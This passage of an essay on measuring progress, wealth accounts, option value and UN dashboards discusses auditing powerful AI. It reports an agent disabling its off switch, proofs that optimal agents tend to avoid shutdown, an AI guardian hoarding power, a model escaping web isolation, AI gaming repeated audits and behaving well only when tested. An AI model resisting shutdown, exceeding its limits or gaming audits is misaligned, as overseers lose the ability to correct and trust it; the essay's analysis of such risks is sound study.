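Arrow and colleagues applied the theory to five countries for the years 1995 to 2000. In China and India, new produced capital alone offset the loss of natural capital per person. Venezuela passed the test only if longer lives counted as a gain in health capital. Health capital was worth more than twice as much as all other capital combined, so the results depend heavily on the value they put on a year of life.

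### What recent accounts show

The World Bank's online summary *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* estimates that real wealth per person grew by 21% worldwide between 1995 and 2020. Human capital made up 60% of total wealth. In more than a quarter of countries, GDP per person rose while wealth per person fell, a decline that an auditor who looked only at GDP would have missed.

The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) reports that produced capital per person rose by 47% and human capital by about 9%, but renewable natural capital, such as farmland, forests and fish, fell by more than 20%.

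The United Nations Environment Programme's *Inclusive Wealth Report 2023* is less encouraging. It covers 163 countries from 1990 to 2019 and finds that total wealth rose by 49% while natural capital fell by 28%. It also reports that wealth per person fell by 5%, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in total wealth. The world's population grew by 45%, from 5.3 to 7.7 billion, so wealth per person should have risen by about 3%.

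Both figures are far below the World Bank's 21%. The two organisations cover different years and different assets, and they value assets differently. Natural capital is about 18% of total wealth in UNEP's accounts, while renewable natural capital is 6% in the World Bank's, a share the World Bank thinks is probably too low. As with measures of poverty, auditors would have to choose an account in advance.

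Neither account would be safe as an objective. The World Bank values human capital as workers' expected future earnings. A retired person therefore adds nothing to human capital but still counts in the population, so wealth per person would rise if retired people died sooner. Automation that ended most people's wages would wipe out most human capital, but total wealth could still rise if enough new machines were added. Arrow and colleagues' account would at least count those early deaths as a loss of health capital.

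Reported stocks can also be wrong. In the 1980s, while the oil exporters' cartel OPEC was considering basing its members' production quotas on their reserves, several members sharply raised their reported reserves without announcing matching discoveries. Wealth accounts count underground oil as natural capital, so a government rewarded for its wealth accounts would also be tempted to overstate its reserves.

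### Large changes at old prices

Even with perfect data, Σ p_i ΔK_i is reliable only for small changes, and a powerful optimizer might make very large ones. Suppose well-being is the square root of the product of forest and machines, and a country has 100 units of each. Well-being is then 100, and both shadow prices are 0.5. An AI can turn each unit of forest into 1.5 machines.

| Forest cut | Forest left | Machines | Change predicted at the old prices | Actual change |
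|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 101.5 | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| 20 | 80 | 130 | +5 | +2 |
| 50 | 50 | 175 | +12.5 | −6.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 250 | +25 | −100 |

At the old prices, every tree the AI cuts looks like a gain, so it cuts them all and well-being drops to zero. The prices were correct at the start, but forest becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. Once half the forest is gone, one unit of what remains is worth 3.5 machines.

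The World Bank's accounts value a stock by multiplying its price by its quantity, which understates what people would lose if the whole stock disappeared. A town that pays $1 for each of 100 units of water would pay much more than $100 to avoid losing all its water.

Updating the prices after every small step would solve the problem in this example. The AI would stop after cutting about 17 units, when one unit of forest had become worth 1.5 machines. In practice, this requires knowing how each price responds to scarcity, and the World Bank says there is little evidence on that. Some ecosystems also collapse suddenly, so prices that looked right one year could be badly wrong the next.

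Shadow prices also depend on a forecast of the whole future economy, which an AI in charge of that economy would largely determine. If the AI planned to replace fishing with synthetic food, the shadow price of fish would fall, and its accounts would then record the loss of the fish as a small loss of wealth. An auditor would need prices based on a forecast that the AI neither made nor controlled.

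The World Bank acknowledges that its method treats different kinds of capital as easy to substitute for one another. It considers this inappropriate for resources that are essential to life, and cites research that humanity has already crossed six of nine "planetary boundaries", such as those for climate and biodiversity. A constraint on total wealth would let an AI deplete such a resource if it built enough machines to offset the loss. Separate minimums for clean water, fertile soil and fish stocks, set in physical units, would not allow this, and would not require anyone to put a price on the last of the water.

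### What waiting is worth

An asset such as a forest may also be valuable because people do not yet know what they will want from it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed how this uncertainty affects irreversible decisions. Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* while studying whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often, even if they do not mind risk.

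Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that being able to learn before choosing can never make waiting less valuable. In the example, people can develop a valley now, later or never, and they will learn the value of development before the later date. If they wait, they can choose the better course in each case, so they can expect the average of the best results. If they had to settle the later decision today, they could expect only the higher of the two courses' average results, which is never more than the average of the best results.

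Suppose an irreversible project will pay either +10 or −6, with equal odds. Waiting long enough to find out which costs 1.

| Choice | If the project is good | If it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Wait, learn, and start only if it is good | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and start anyway | 9 | −7 | 1 |

Starting now is worth 2, so the project would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting to learn is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so waiting is better.

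Economists use "option value" for two different figures here. The gain from waiting rather than starting now, 4 − 2 = 2, is the concept that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment. The gain from learning, for someone who will wait anyway, is 4 − 1 = 3. This is Arrow and Fisher's concept, often called *quasi-option value*. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) shows that the two generally differ, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. A rule for an AI would have to specify which one to use. An AI that compared the 3 with the 2 it could get by starting now would correctly choose to wait here, but in other cases it would also have to count what a delayed project is worth without learning.

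Starting now would be better than waiting if the delay took more than 3 off the payoff. If the delay took off only 1, starting now would be better once the chance of a good result exceeded five in six. An AI that overestimated this chance would therefore see little reason to wait, and would be most likely to skip the delay when its confidence was misplaced.

The theory also has exceptions. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, find that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Learning may also require action, since a small trial of a new drug can teach doctors more than years of waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some standard conclusions change when people can partially develop a place.

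Option value helps an AI decide when to act, but it would be a strange objective to maximise. It rises with uncertainty, so an AI rewarded for it could increase its reward by making the future riskier. If the project paid +20 or −16 instead, starting now would still be worth 2, but waiting to learn the outcome would be worth 9. The project's option value in Dixit and Pindyck's sense would rise from 2 to 7.

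### Measuring a set of options

The valley example has one choice and two known payoffs, but a civilization has countless options and nobody can list their payoffs. Economists have therefore also looked for ways to value a whole set of options.

In 1979 David Kreps considered someone who must book a restaurant before knowing what they will feel like eating. A menu with both fish and meat may be better for them than a menu with only one of them. Kreps assumed that extra dishes never make a menu worse, and that dishes that add nothing to a menu also add nothing to any longer menu that contains it. Anyone whose preferences fit these conditions ranks menus as if they imagined several possible future tastes and added up the value of the best dish for each.

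This approach gives no credit for dishes that no future taste would favour, so an AI could not raise the score with useless switches, as it could with *empowerment*. But it infers the possible tastes from how a person ranks menus today. People who will live in 2200 cannot rank menus yet, so somebody would have to guess their tastes.

In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu tried to measure freedom of choice without using preferences at all. They proposed three axioms:

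- If two people have only one option each, neither has more freedom than the other.
- Having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which set offers more freedom.

Together, these harmless-sounding axioms allow only one ranking, which is by number of options. By the first axiom, someone who can travel only by train is as free as someone who can travel only by red car. If both can now also travel by blue car, they are still equally free by the third axiom, although one can choose between a train and a car and the other only between colours. Repeating this step shows that all sets of the same size must tie. Pattanaik and Xu recognised that this was unsatisfactory. An AI that maximised the number of options could increase it by replacing every railway with two more colours of car.

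Martin Weitzman's 1992 measure of diversity avoids this by using the distances between options. Weitzman applied it to the question of which species to save, but it works for transport too. Suppose the two cars are 1 unit apart and the train is 10 units from each. The red car and the train together score 10. Adding the blue car raises the score by 1, its distance from the nearest option already there, for a total of 11. The score would fall by 1 without the blue car and by 10 without the train, which seems about right.

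Distance measures how unusual an option is, not whether anyone would want it, so new poisons raise the score, as they do with open-endedness. In 2002 Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proposed a measure that can avoid this. It gives a weight to each feature that people care about and adds up the weights of all features that at least one option has. Designers can give poisonousness a weight of zero so that it adds nothing to the score. If road travel and rail travel have weights of 5 each, and red and blue have weights of 1 each, the red car and the blue car score 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, while the red car and the train score 5 + 1 + 5 = 11.

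Someone still has to choose the features and their weights, the problem that divided Sen and Nussbaum. The measure also gives full credit for a feature as soon as one option has it. One train a year would count as much as one every ten minutes, so an AI could keep the score high by preserving one token example of each feature.

### Penalties for closing off options

Starting in 2018, AI researchers tried a less ambitious use of the same idea. They gave an agent an ordinary task and penalized it for closing off options along the way. They hoped this would keep the agent from breaking things nobody had thought to mention.

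Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *relative reachability*, which penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. It compares how easily the agent can reach each state after its action with how easily it could have reached that state in a *baseline*, such as the world in which it had done nothing. Suppose each step needed to reach a state multiplies its reachability by 0.9. A state two steps away in the baseline has a reachability of 0.81. If the agent's action puts it five steps away, its reachability drops to 0.59, a loss of 0.22. If the action makes the state impossible to reach, the loss is the full 0.81. The penalty is the average loss over all states, so the agent gets a larger penalty for breaking a vase than for moving it.

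In their experiments in small grid worlds, the agent's behavior depended heavily on the baseline. In one experiment, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a person who was about to eat it. An agent that used the starting state as its baseline took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. Researchers call this *interference*. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. An agent whose baseline was a world in which it had never acted collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be broken, because the vase would have broken in that world. By the same logic, an AI could cure a patient and then let the patient die. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both failures by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

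*Attainable utility preservation*, by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, uses goals instead of states. The agent has a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue. Before each action, it estimates how much the action would change its ability to achieve each of these goals, compared with doing nothing, and it receives a penalty proportional to the average change. In the 2020 version of the paper, the agent learned not to push a box into a corner where the box would be stuck, even though the extra goals were random.

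This penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. In a test with an off switch, an agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch, because staying on let it do more. An agent penalized for both gains and losses left the switch alone.

Later in 2020, Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a much larger simulated world where patterns of cells grow and die. A single random extra goal was enough to reduce accidental damage in most tasks, usually with a modest loss in performance. Also in 2020, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for remaining able to do possible future tasks, and used a baseline policy to remove the incentive to interfere. In 2022, Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had agents consider how their actions would affect what others could do later.

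These experiments are now old, and all took place in simple simulations. They leave several problems:

- **Inaction.** Almost every useful action closes off something. If the penalty is large enough to prevent all serious damage, the agent may do nothing, even during an epidemic.
- **Delegation.** Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could build a second agent to do the job. If the second agent also held back the first, so that its abilities never changed, the first would pay almost no penalty.
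- **The wrong options.** Most of these methods measure what the agent can do. An AI that could regrow a forest in a week would pay little for cutting it down, even if people could never regrow it themselves.

The last problem also matters for audits. Before a major decision, auditors should ask who could reverse it without the AI's help and what reversing it would take.

### Keeping humanity's options open

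Philosophers have applied similar reasoning to the whole human future. Nick Bostrom defines an *existential catastrophe* as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent, drastic loss of its potential for a good future. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe. People don't know what the best future would be, so they should protect their ability to find out and act on what they learn.

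The rule suits people who also care about other things. An AI that took it literally would treat every future without a catastrophe as equally good. It might put everyone under constant surveillance for a century to lower the risk by one part in a billion, so long as the surveillance was not permanent.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there. It could then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best before taking any irreversible steps towards it. Ord calls this second stage the *long reflection*.

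*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that there may be more to gain from improving the future than from avoiding catastrophe. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and the futures in which it survives are on average 10% as good as they could be. Removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 10% = 2% of the best possible value. Leaving the risk unchanged but making those futures as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90% = 72%, which is 36 times as much. These numbers are illustrative, though close to MacAskill's own views, and the comparison leaves out how hard each task is. MacAskill thinks improving the future is probably harder than protecting survival, and considers this the strongest argument against giving priority to improving the future.

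MacAskill wants humanity to aim first for *viatopia*, a state from which society can steer itself towards a very good outcome, whatever that turns out to be, rather than commit to a particular utopia. Such a society would probably have very low existential risk, many moral views, many possible futures still open and careful ways of making major decisions. An AI would need a formula to maximise these features, and every formula so far for measuring open options has had loopholes. People could still use the description as a checklist when they judge what an AI has done.

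### The cost of delay

Each year of waiting harms some people, who may not benefit from it. Someone who dies of a disease that an AI could have cured gains nothing from a wiser civilization a thousand years later.

In 2003 Bostrom calculated that delay would lose only a small share of the future's value, because galaxies will last for billions of years. For a utilitarian who gives possible future people the same weight as people alive now, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who gives much more weight to present people would accept only a short delay.

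Delay can also be dangerous. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years of reflection is about 37%. That is why Ord would make the world safe first. But if making the world safe requires powerful AI, people may have to make some of the biggest decisions before they have had time to reflect.

### Whether people would use their options well

In the project example, waiting was worth 4 because people learned something, and would have been worth only 1 otherwise. A long reflection would also lose much of its value if people learned nothing from it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives reasons to doubt that people would converge on good values even with superintelligent advice.

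People now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both help with almost any goal. That agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. Someone who values pleasure might want a life of undifferentiated bliss, while someone who values satisfied preferences might see that life as nearly worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people today to walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot and are still close together. After a hundred miles, even small differences in direction would leave them far apart.

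Past moral progress is weak evidence that reflection will succeed. Modern people judge progress by modern values, so history seems to have moved in the right direction. Some improvements also happened because mistreated groups could protest, which animals such as chickens cannot do. AI could correct factual and logical errors, but people who start from different values may still reach different conclusions, and some may not care what they would conclude on reflection.

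The objection is strong against anyone who expects reflection to settle everything. It is a weaker reason to commit early, because people who cannot agree after long thought are unlikely to have chosen well before it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that groups with different values could reach a very good future through trade and compromise. If so, a society needs to keep its options open and also preserve several independent groups, each with enough power to bargain.

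### Who guards the options

Keeping options open means stopping people from closing them. If one company wanted to release machines that would copy themselves across the galaxy, a guardian of the long reflection would have to prevent it and stay strong enough to prevent every similar attempt for centuries. That strength would also let the guardian close off more options than anyone else could.

An AI guardian might also protect its own options. In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved that, in many simple environments, the best strategy for most goals keeps more options available to the agent, which often includes avoiding shutdown. An AI told to preserve "options" in general could reasonably conclude that it should gather resources and stay switched on.

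Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that reflection may not converge. A global dictator who reflected sincerely could still end up somewhere that most people would hate, and nobody else would be able to object. This is a reason to reject a view that they found a surprising number of their draft readers held, that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a very good future by working out what was valuable and then pursuing it.

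MacAskill lists preventing autocracy, governing space, slowing the growth of AI capabilities and making commitments explicitly temporary as ways to keep options open. An expiry date would be especially useful for the guardian's powers. They could lapse every few years unless several independent groups renewed them, so the guardian's opponents would only have to withhold consent to end them. But the guardian would have to remain weak enough for those groups to enforce the lapse, and a guardian that weak might fail to stop a determined company or state.

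## Dashboards and audits: checking an AI against many indicators

Someone who doesn't trust any single measure of progress could watch many at once on a *dashboard*, a set of indicators read side by side rather than combined into one number. Several governments already publish dashboards, and in 2026 a group of experts proposed one for the whole world. People could also use a dashboard to check a powerful AI, provided they can collect figures the AI doesn't control and act on them in time.

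### The UN's 31 indicators

In 2024, UN member states asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. The following year, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 14 experts to the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP. Their proposal, *Counting What Counts*, came out in May 2026 and has 31 indicators in four components.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
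| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, the Multidimensional Poverty Index |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Environmental assets, trust in other people |

Nearly half of the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries can start with data they already have.

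The group chose outcomes, such as how long people live in good health, and left out *enablers*, such as research, technology and the capacity of the state, to keep the dashboard easy to interpret. This suits an audit of an AI, which could otherwise earn credit for building laboratories even if they produced no discoveries. But enablers often change first. A state losing its ability to govern may keep delivering good health and incomes for years, and the dashboard would show little of the decline until health or incomes fell. The distinction between outcomes and enablers is also unclear in places. For example, one of the 31 indicators is the share of rural people who live within 2 km of an all-season road, but a road is surely a means to something else.

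The group writes that some violations of human rights, such as torture, forced disappearances and extrajudicial killings, "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics". It wants legal commitments, qualitative monitoring and strong institutions to deal with them. Designers of an AI have a further reason to keep these violations off a dashboard. An AI that treated torture as one more indicator could accept some of it in exchange for lower emissions, which a flat prohibition would rule out.

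### Why the experts did not agree on one number

When incomes rise and loneliness gets worse, a dashboard doesn't show whether a country is better off overall. GDP always provides a single result, which is partly why governments still rely on it. The group therefore recommended developing a few headline numbers to publish alongside GDP, and described two examples.

The simpler one adjusts average household income for inequality. The adjustment compares a country's inequality with a fixed reference level, the global median in some base year. The group did not settle on a formula, but one possibility uses the Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it:

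score = average income × (1 − Gini) / (1 − reference Gini)

Suppose the reference Gini is 0.4. A country with an average income of $20,000 scores about $23,300 if its Gini is 0.3 and $16,700 if its Gini is 0.5. Now suppose automation raises its average income to $25,000, but 1% of people receive 90% of the total. The Gini is then at least 0.89, so the score is at most about $4,600, even though GDP has grown.

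The broader option starts from the same figure and lowers it when health, the environment or something else falls short of a benchmark. If poor health reduced the first country's score by a tenth, the score would fall from $23,300 to about $21,000. As with the ceilings in the HDI, an AI could let health decline to the benchmark without lowering the score.

The experts could not agree on either number, or on any other. They write that no universally accepted way of combining the dimensions exists, and they describe what is wrong with each way of choosing weights:

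- Statistical methods, such as the principal components that Turchin and colleagues used for past societies, hide the value judgements.
- Equal weights, as in the HDI, are easy to explain but arbitrary.
- Weights from experts or public consultations depend on who takes part and how somebody frames the questions.
- Weights based on people's own preferences have the best justification in theory, but researchers have good estimates for only a few dimensions, such as life expectancy.

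Governments are no closer to agreement. Spain and Guyana led the first round of talks, and the United Nations (2026) announced on 10 November that the process was resuming under Spain and Malaysia. They plan consultations on particular themes, then negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. A September paper that drew on more than 160 submissions describes three camps, which favor no headline number, a few headline numbers, or a single index. IISD reports that George Gray Molina of UNDP has suggested an index could evolve later.

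Bizikova and Adhikari found the same split in articles responding to the proposal. Some commentators think that only a single index can compete with GDP, and that governments will find 31 indicators too many to act on. Others think that reducing well-being to one figure would defeat the purpose of moving beyond GDP. In 2025, Sabina Alkire, Maya Evans and James Foster suggested a compromise in which the new framework would include a small suite of measures that count people's deprivations, as the Multidimensional Poverty Index does.

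If only people used these measures, both sides could probably have what they want, with an index for the press and a dashboard for government ministries. An official index would carry an extra risk once powerful AI was available, because it would be a ready-made objective endorsed by the UN.

### What an optimizer does with a dashboard

An AI that has to choose a policy faces the problem that divided the experts. With only a list of indicators, it can reject any policy that is worse than another on all of them. The remaining policies each do better on some indicators and worse on others, so the AI needs a rule for choosing among them, such as weights, minimum levels or an order of priority.

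Suppose the AI is considering three policies and expects these results, on scales from 0 to 10:

| Policy | Income | Health | Trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 3 | 19 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 5 | 16 |

- With equal weights, the AI picks A, which has the highest total.
- With a floor of 4 under each indicator, it rejects A because of trust, and picks B as the better of the other two.
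- With health first in order of priority, it picks C.

The forecasts are the same each time, so the rule alone determines whether people end up rich and distrustful or healthy and poor. The details of a rule matter too. If trust counts three times as much as income or health, the totals become 25, 27 and 26, and the weighted rule selects B.

Each rule also has a familiar weakness. Weights let a gain in income offset a loss of trust, as in Ruan and colleagues' index. A strict priority lets the smallest gain in health outweigh any loss elsewhere, which was Sen's objection. Under floors, the AI can lower indicators to their minimums in exchange for gains elsewhere. If it searched longer and found a policy that scored 10 for income and the minimum of 4 for both health and trust, that policy would beat B by 18 to 17.

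If designers don't state a rule for trading income against trust, the AI's choices will still imply a rate of exchange between them. The designers will learn that rate only by watching how much of one the AI gives up for the other.

People who use a dashboard for an audit are in a better position because they can see that trust fell from 5 to 3, ask why, and argue about whether it was worth it. They don't need to agree on the weights beforehand, but they do need to agree on which changes are bad enough to justify stepping in.

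### An audit, step by step

Suppose a government lets an AI run the job centres in 20 of its 40 districts. The AI's objective is to maximise the number of unemployed people who start a job within three months.

The auditors first choose held-out indicators by considering how the AI could raise its score without helping anyone. It might push people into badly paid jobs, which would show up in household incomes, or turn away people who are hard to place, which would show up in satisfaction with public services. Both indicators are on the UN's list. Because that list is public, a capable AI could keep only those indicators from getting worse. The auditors might therefore add a few measures that they publish only afterwards.

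Then somebody has to collect the data without help from the AI or from anyone who gains from its success, since people tend to inflate their own results. The UN expert group would like national surveys of life satisfaction and loneliness to replace those of Gallup, a private polling company. That would give countries more control over their statistics. But if a government has staked its reputation on the AI, a pollster outside its control is better for an audit. The group also sees promise in using AI to process data, though auditors would have to make sure they weren't using a copy of the system they were checking.

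Next, they estimate what would have happened without the AI. Ideally the government chose the 20 districts by lottery, so that the other 20 show what ordinary job centres would have achieved. If satisfaction falls from 62% to 57% in the AI's districts and from 62% to 61% in the others, the AI probably accounts for about 4 points of the fall. The comparison can mislead if the AI affects both groups. Suppose it places its own clients in 100 jobs that people from the other districts would otherwise have taken. The gap between the groups grows by 200 jobs, although the total number of jobs is the same.

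The auditors should set the thresholds for action before they see the results, and allow for chance. If they survey 1,000 people in each group before and after, chance alone could move the estimate by 6 points, so they could not be sure that the fall of 4 points was real. With 10,000 people in each survey, the margin shrinks to about 2 points. Watching many indicators also makes false alarms more likely. If each of 31 independent indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an AI that does no harm will set off at least one alarm about 80% of the time. Stricter thresholds would reduce the false alarms but miss more real harm. It is better to treat a first alarm as a reason to run another survey, unless the possible harm is too serious to wait.

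Finally, somebody must have the power to act. The minister who introduced the AI is a poor choice because, as Goodhart observed, authorities want to show they have met their targets. A court or an elected council could have the right to hand the job centres back to human staff. That right is of little use if the staff have left or forgotten how to do the work, so the government has to keep trained staff on the payroll, even if they are never needed.

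### How repeated audits become training

An audit can lose its value even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the AI's objective tends to produce versions that mistreat people who are hard to place, and the audit catches such a version nine times in ten. The developer makes changes after every failure and tries again. If the changes don't fix the underlying problem and each audit is an independent test, the chance that at least one bad version has passed is 65% after ten attempts and 88% after twenty. The developer has in effect searched for a version that passes, so the developer and the AI together optimize for passing the audit, even though nobody trained the AI on it.

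More detailed feedback helps a developer find a way to pass the audit faster. A developer told only that the AI failed has to guess why, while one told that satisfaction fell among people over 50 can train the AI to be polite to them. The next audit will then look better whether or not those people find work. But developers also need detailed feedback to identify and fix real faults.

An indicator becomes less useful for audits once auditors have used it to correct the AI. They can keep it in the developer's tests and judge the next version on a new one. They can also reserve a final set of indicators for deciding whether to release the AI, and give the developer only one try on that set. Machine learning researchers similarly keep test data separate from training data. But there are only so many good indicators, and ones like income and health are hard to replace once a developer has learned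 to tune for them.

The UN's plans could make indicators less useful for audits in the same way. The expert group wants governments to build the dashboard into budgets and accountability, and expects comparisons between countries to create incentives for improvement. If that works, ministries will have a reason to improve all 31 indicators, and some will use AI to do it. The indicators would then be less useful for detecting what the AI had done wrong. That isn't a good reason to reject the plan, since governments already have targets and these are better than most. But auditors would need some indicators that no ministry gets credit for improving.

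### Late figures and missing comparisons

Data for several of the 31 indicators are delayed by two to four years on average. In early 2026, the latest figures for healthy life expectancy were from 2021, and those for fine particles in city air were from 2019. The biodiversity index stopped in 2014. Only 18% of countries have data on satisfaction with public services, the indicator that mattered most in the job centre example. With such delays, auditors checking an AI that started work in January 2027 might see the first results in 2029 or later, after its developer had replaced it several times. A well-funded audit can run its own surveys every few months, but some harms, such as lost skills or worse health, take years to appear.

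Attributing a change to AI gets harder as AI spreads. The job centres had 20 districts without the AI for comparison. When most people in every district use chatbots, no such group is left, and a rise in loneliness could come from chatbots, housing costs or something else. Statisticians can compare heavy users with light ones, but loneliness may itself lead people to use chatbots more.

An AI that talks to jobseekers every day could also lower their expectations, which would make satisfaction surveys less reliable. Pay records would still show whether a job paid badly. AI models can often tell when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a trial is limited evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

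### Could a dashboard reveal a loss of human influence?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a kind of harm that every audit described so far might miss. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, that need weakens, and the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

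This can happen without any AI seizing power. Companies that refuse to automate lose business to those that do, and governments that let AI draft their laws work faster than those that don't. The changes also reinforce each other, because businesses that no longer depend on workers can use their money to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human control over the future.

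A serious objection is that people would still own the machines and have votes, and an AI that did what its owners wanted could warn them and help them keep control. This objection is strongest if people can act together, because each owner may want humanity to keep its influence but not want to be the one paying for slower human workers. It is also weaker for people who own no machines.

Most of the UN's indicators could improve while this happened, and people might be richer, healthier and more satisfied than ever. A few would give hints. The wealth share of the richest 1% might rise. The rate of labour underutilisation would rise at first, but it leaves out people who neither look for work nor are available for it, so it could fall again once people gave up on working. Confidence in the civil service might even increase if AI ran it well. The group left out most of what would be informative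 here by excluding enablers such as governance.

Auditors would therefore need indicators of how far institutions still depend on people, and of whether people could still take over. Some candidates are:

| Indicator | Warning sign | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of national income that people earn by working | It falls while GDP rises | Ordinary changes in industry also move it |
| Share of public revenue that comes from taxes on wages | The state can pay its way without workers | Finding oil has the same effect |
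| Share of planted errors in AI advice that officials catch | Officials approve more of the errors | Officials may learn to spot the planted ones |
| Time an office needs to resume work with its AI switched off | Each drill takes longer | Staff may prepare for a drill they expect |

Planting errors in the AI's recommendations is more informative than counting how often officials overrule it. If they overrule it once in a thousand cases, either its advice is excellent or they have stopped reading it. If an auditor plants 100 bad recommendations and officials approve 95 of them, the auditor knows that they have stopped reading the advice.

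Researchers began to measure AI's effects on individual people's agency in 2026. *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs about reality or judgement of what matters, or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these were more common when people asked about relationships and lifestyle, and became more common over time. In some, users had Claude write entire personal messages and seem to have sent them unchanged. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these harms, so ratings would be a bad indicator of agency and a worse objective.

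The study relied on an automated system to judge the potential for harm and couldn't track what happened to people afterwards. Shen and Tamkin's experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, comes closer to measuring an effect, though it was small and covered one short task. They had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had learned with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others.

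Both studies measure individuals, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions. Someone can have sound beliefs and good skills in a country where neither employers nor the government needs them. The income and revenue indicators in the table would be better evidence of whether people are needed, and a statistical office could start publishing them now.

### The audits that AI companies have promised

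On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes outside audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have since agreed to. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

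According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the controls should track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, test whether models meet safety requirements, and block cyberattacks. The auditor verifies that these controls work, which is worth doing because an OpenAI model had already got past a barrier meant to isolate it from the web. But none of these controls measures social outcomes, so an auditor could approve all of them at a company whose products were making people lonelier or less able to work without them.

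The audits may be weak even within their own scope. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of the audit. The criticism is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them.

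It would be unreasonable to expect one company's auditor to measure national wages or loneliness, because the six companies' products affect the same people and statistical offices are better placed to count them. The companies could make that work much easier by giving statisticians figures on how much people in each region use AI, and by releasing some new products a few months early in randomly chosen regions. The statisticians would then have the comparison groups they now lack.
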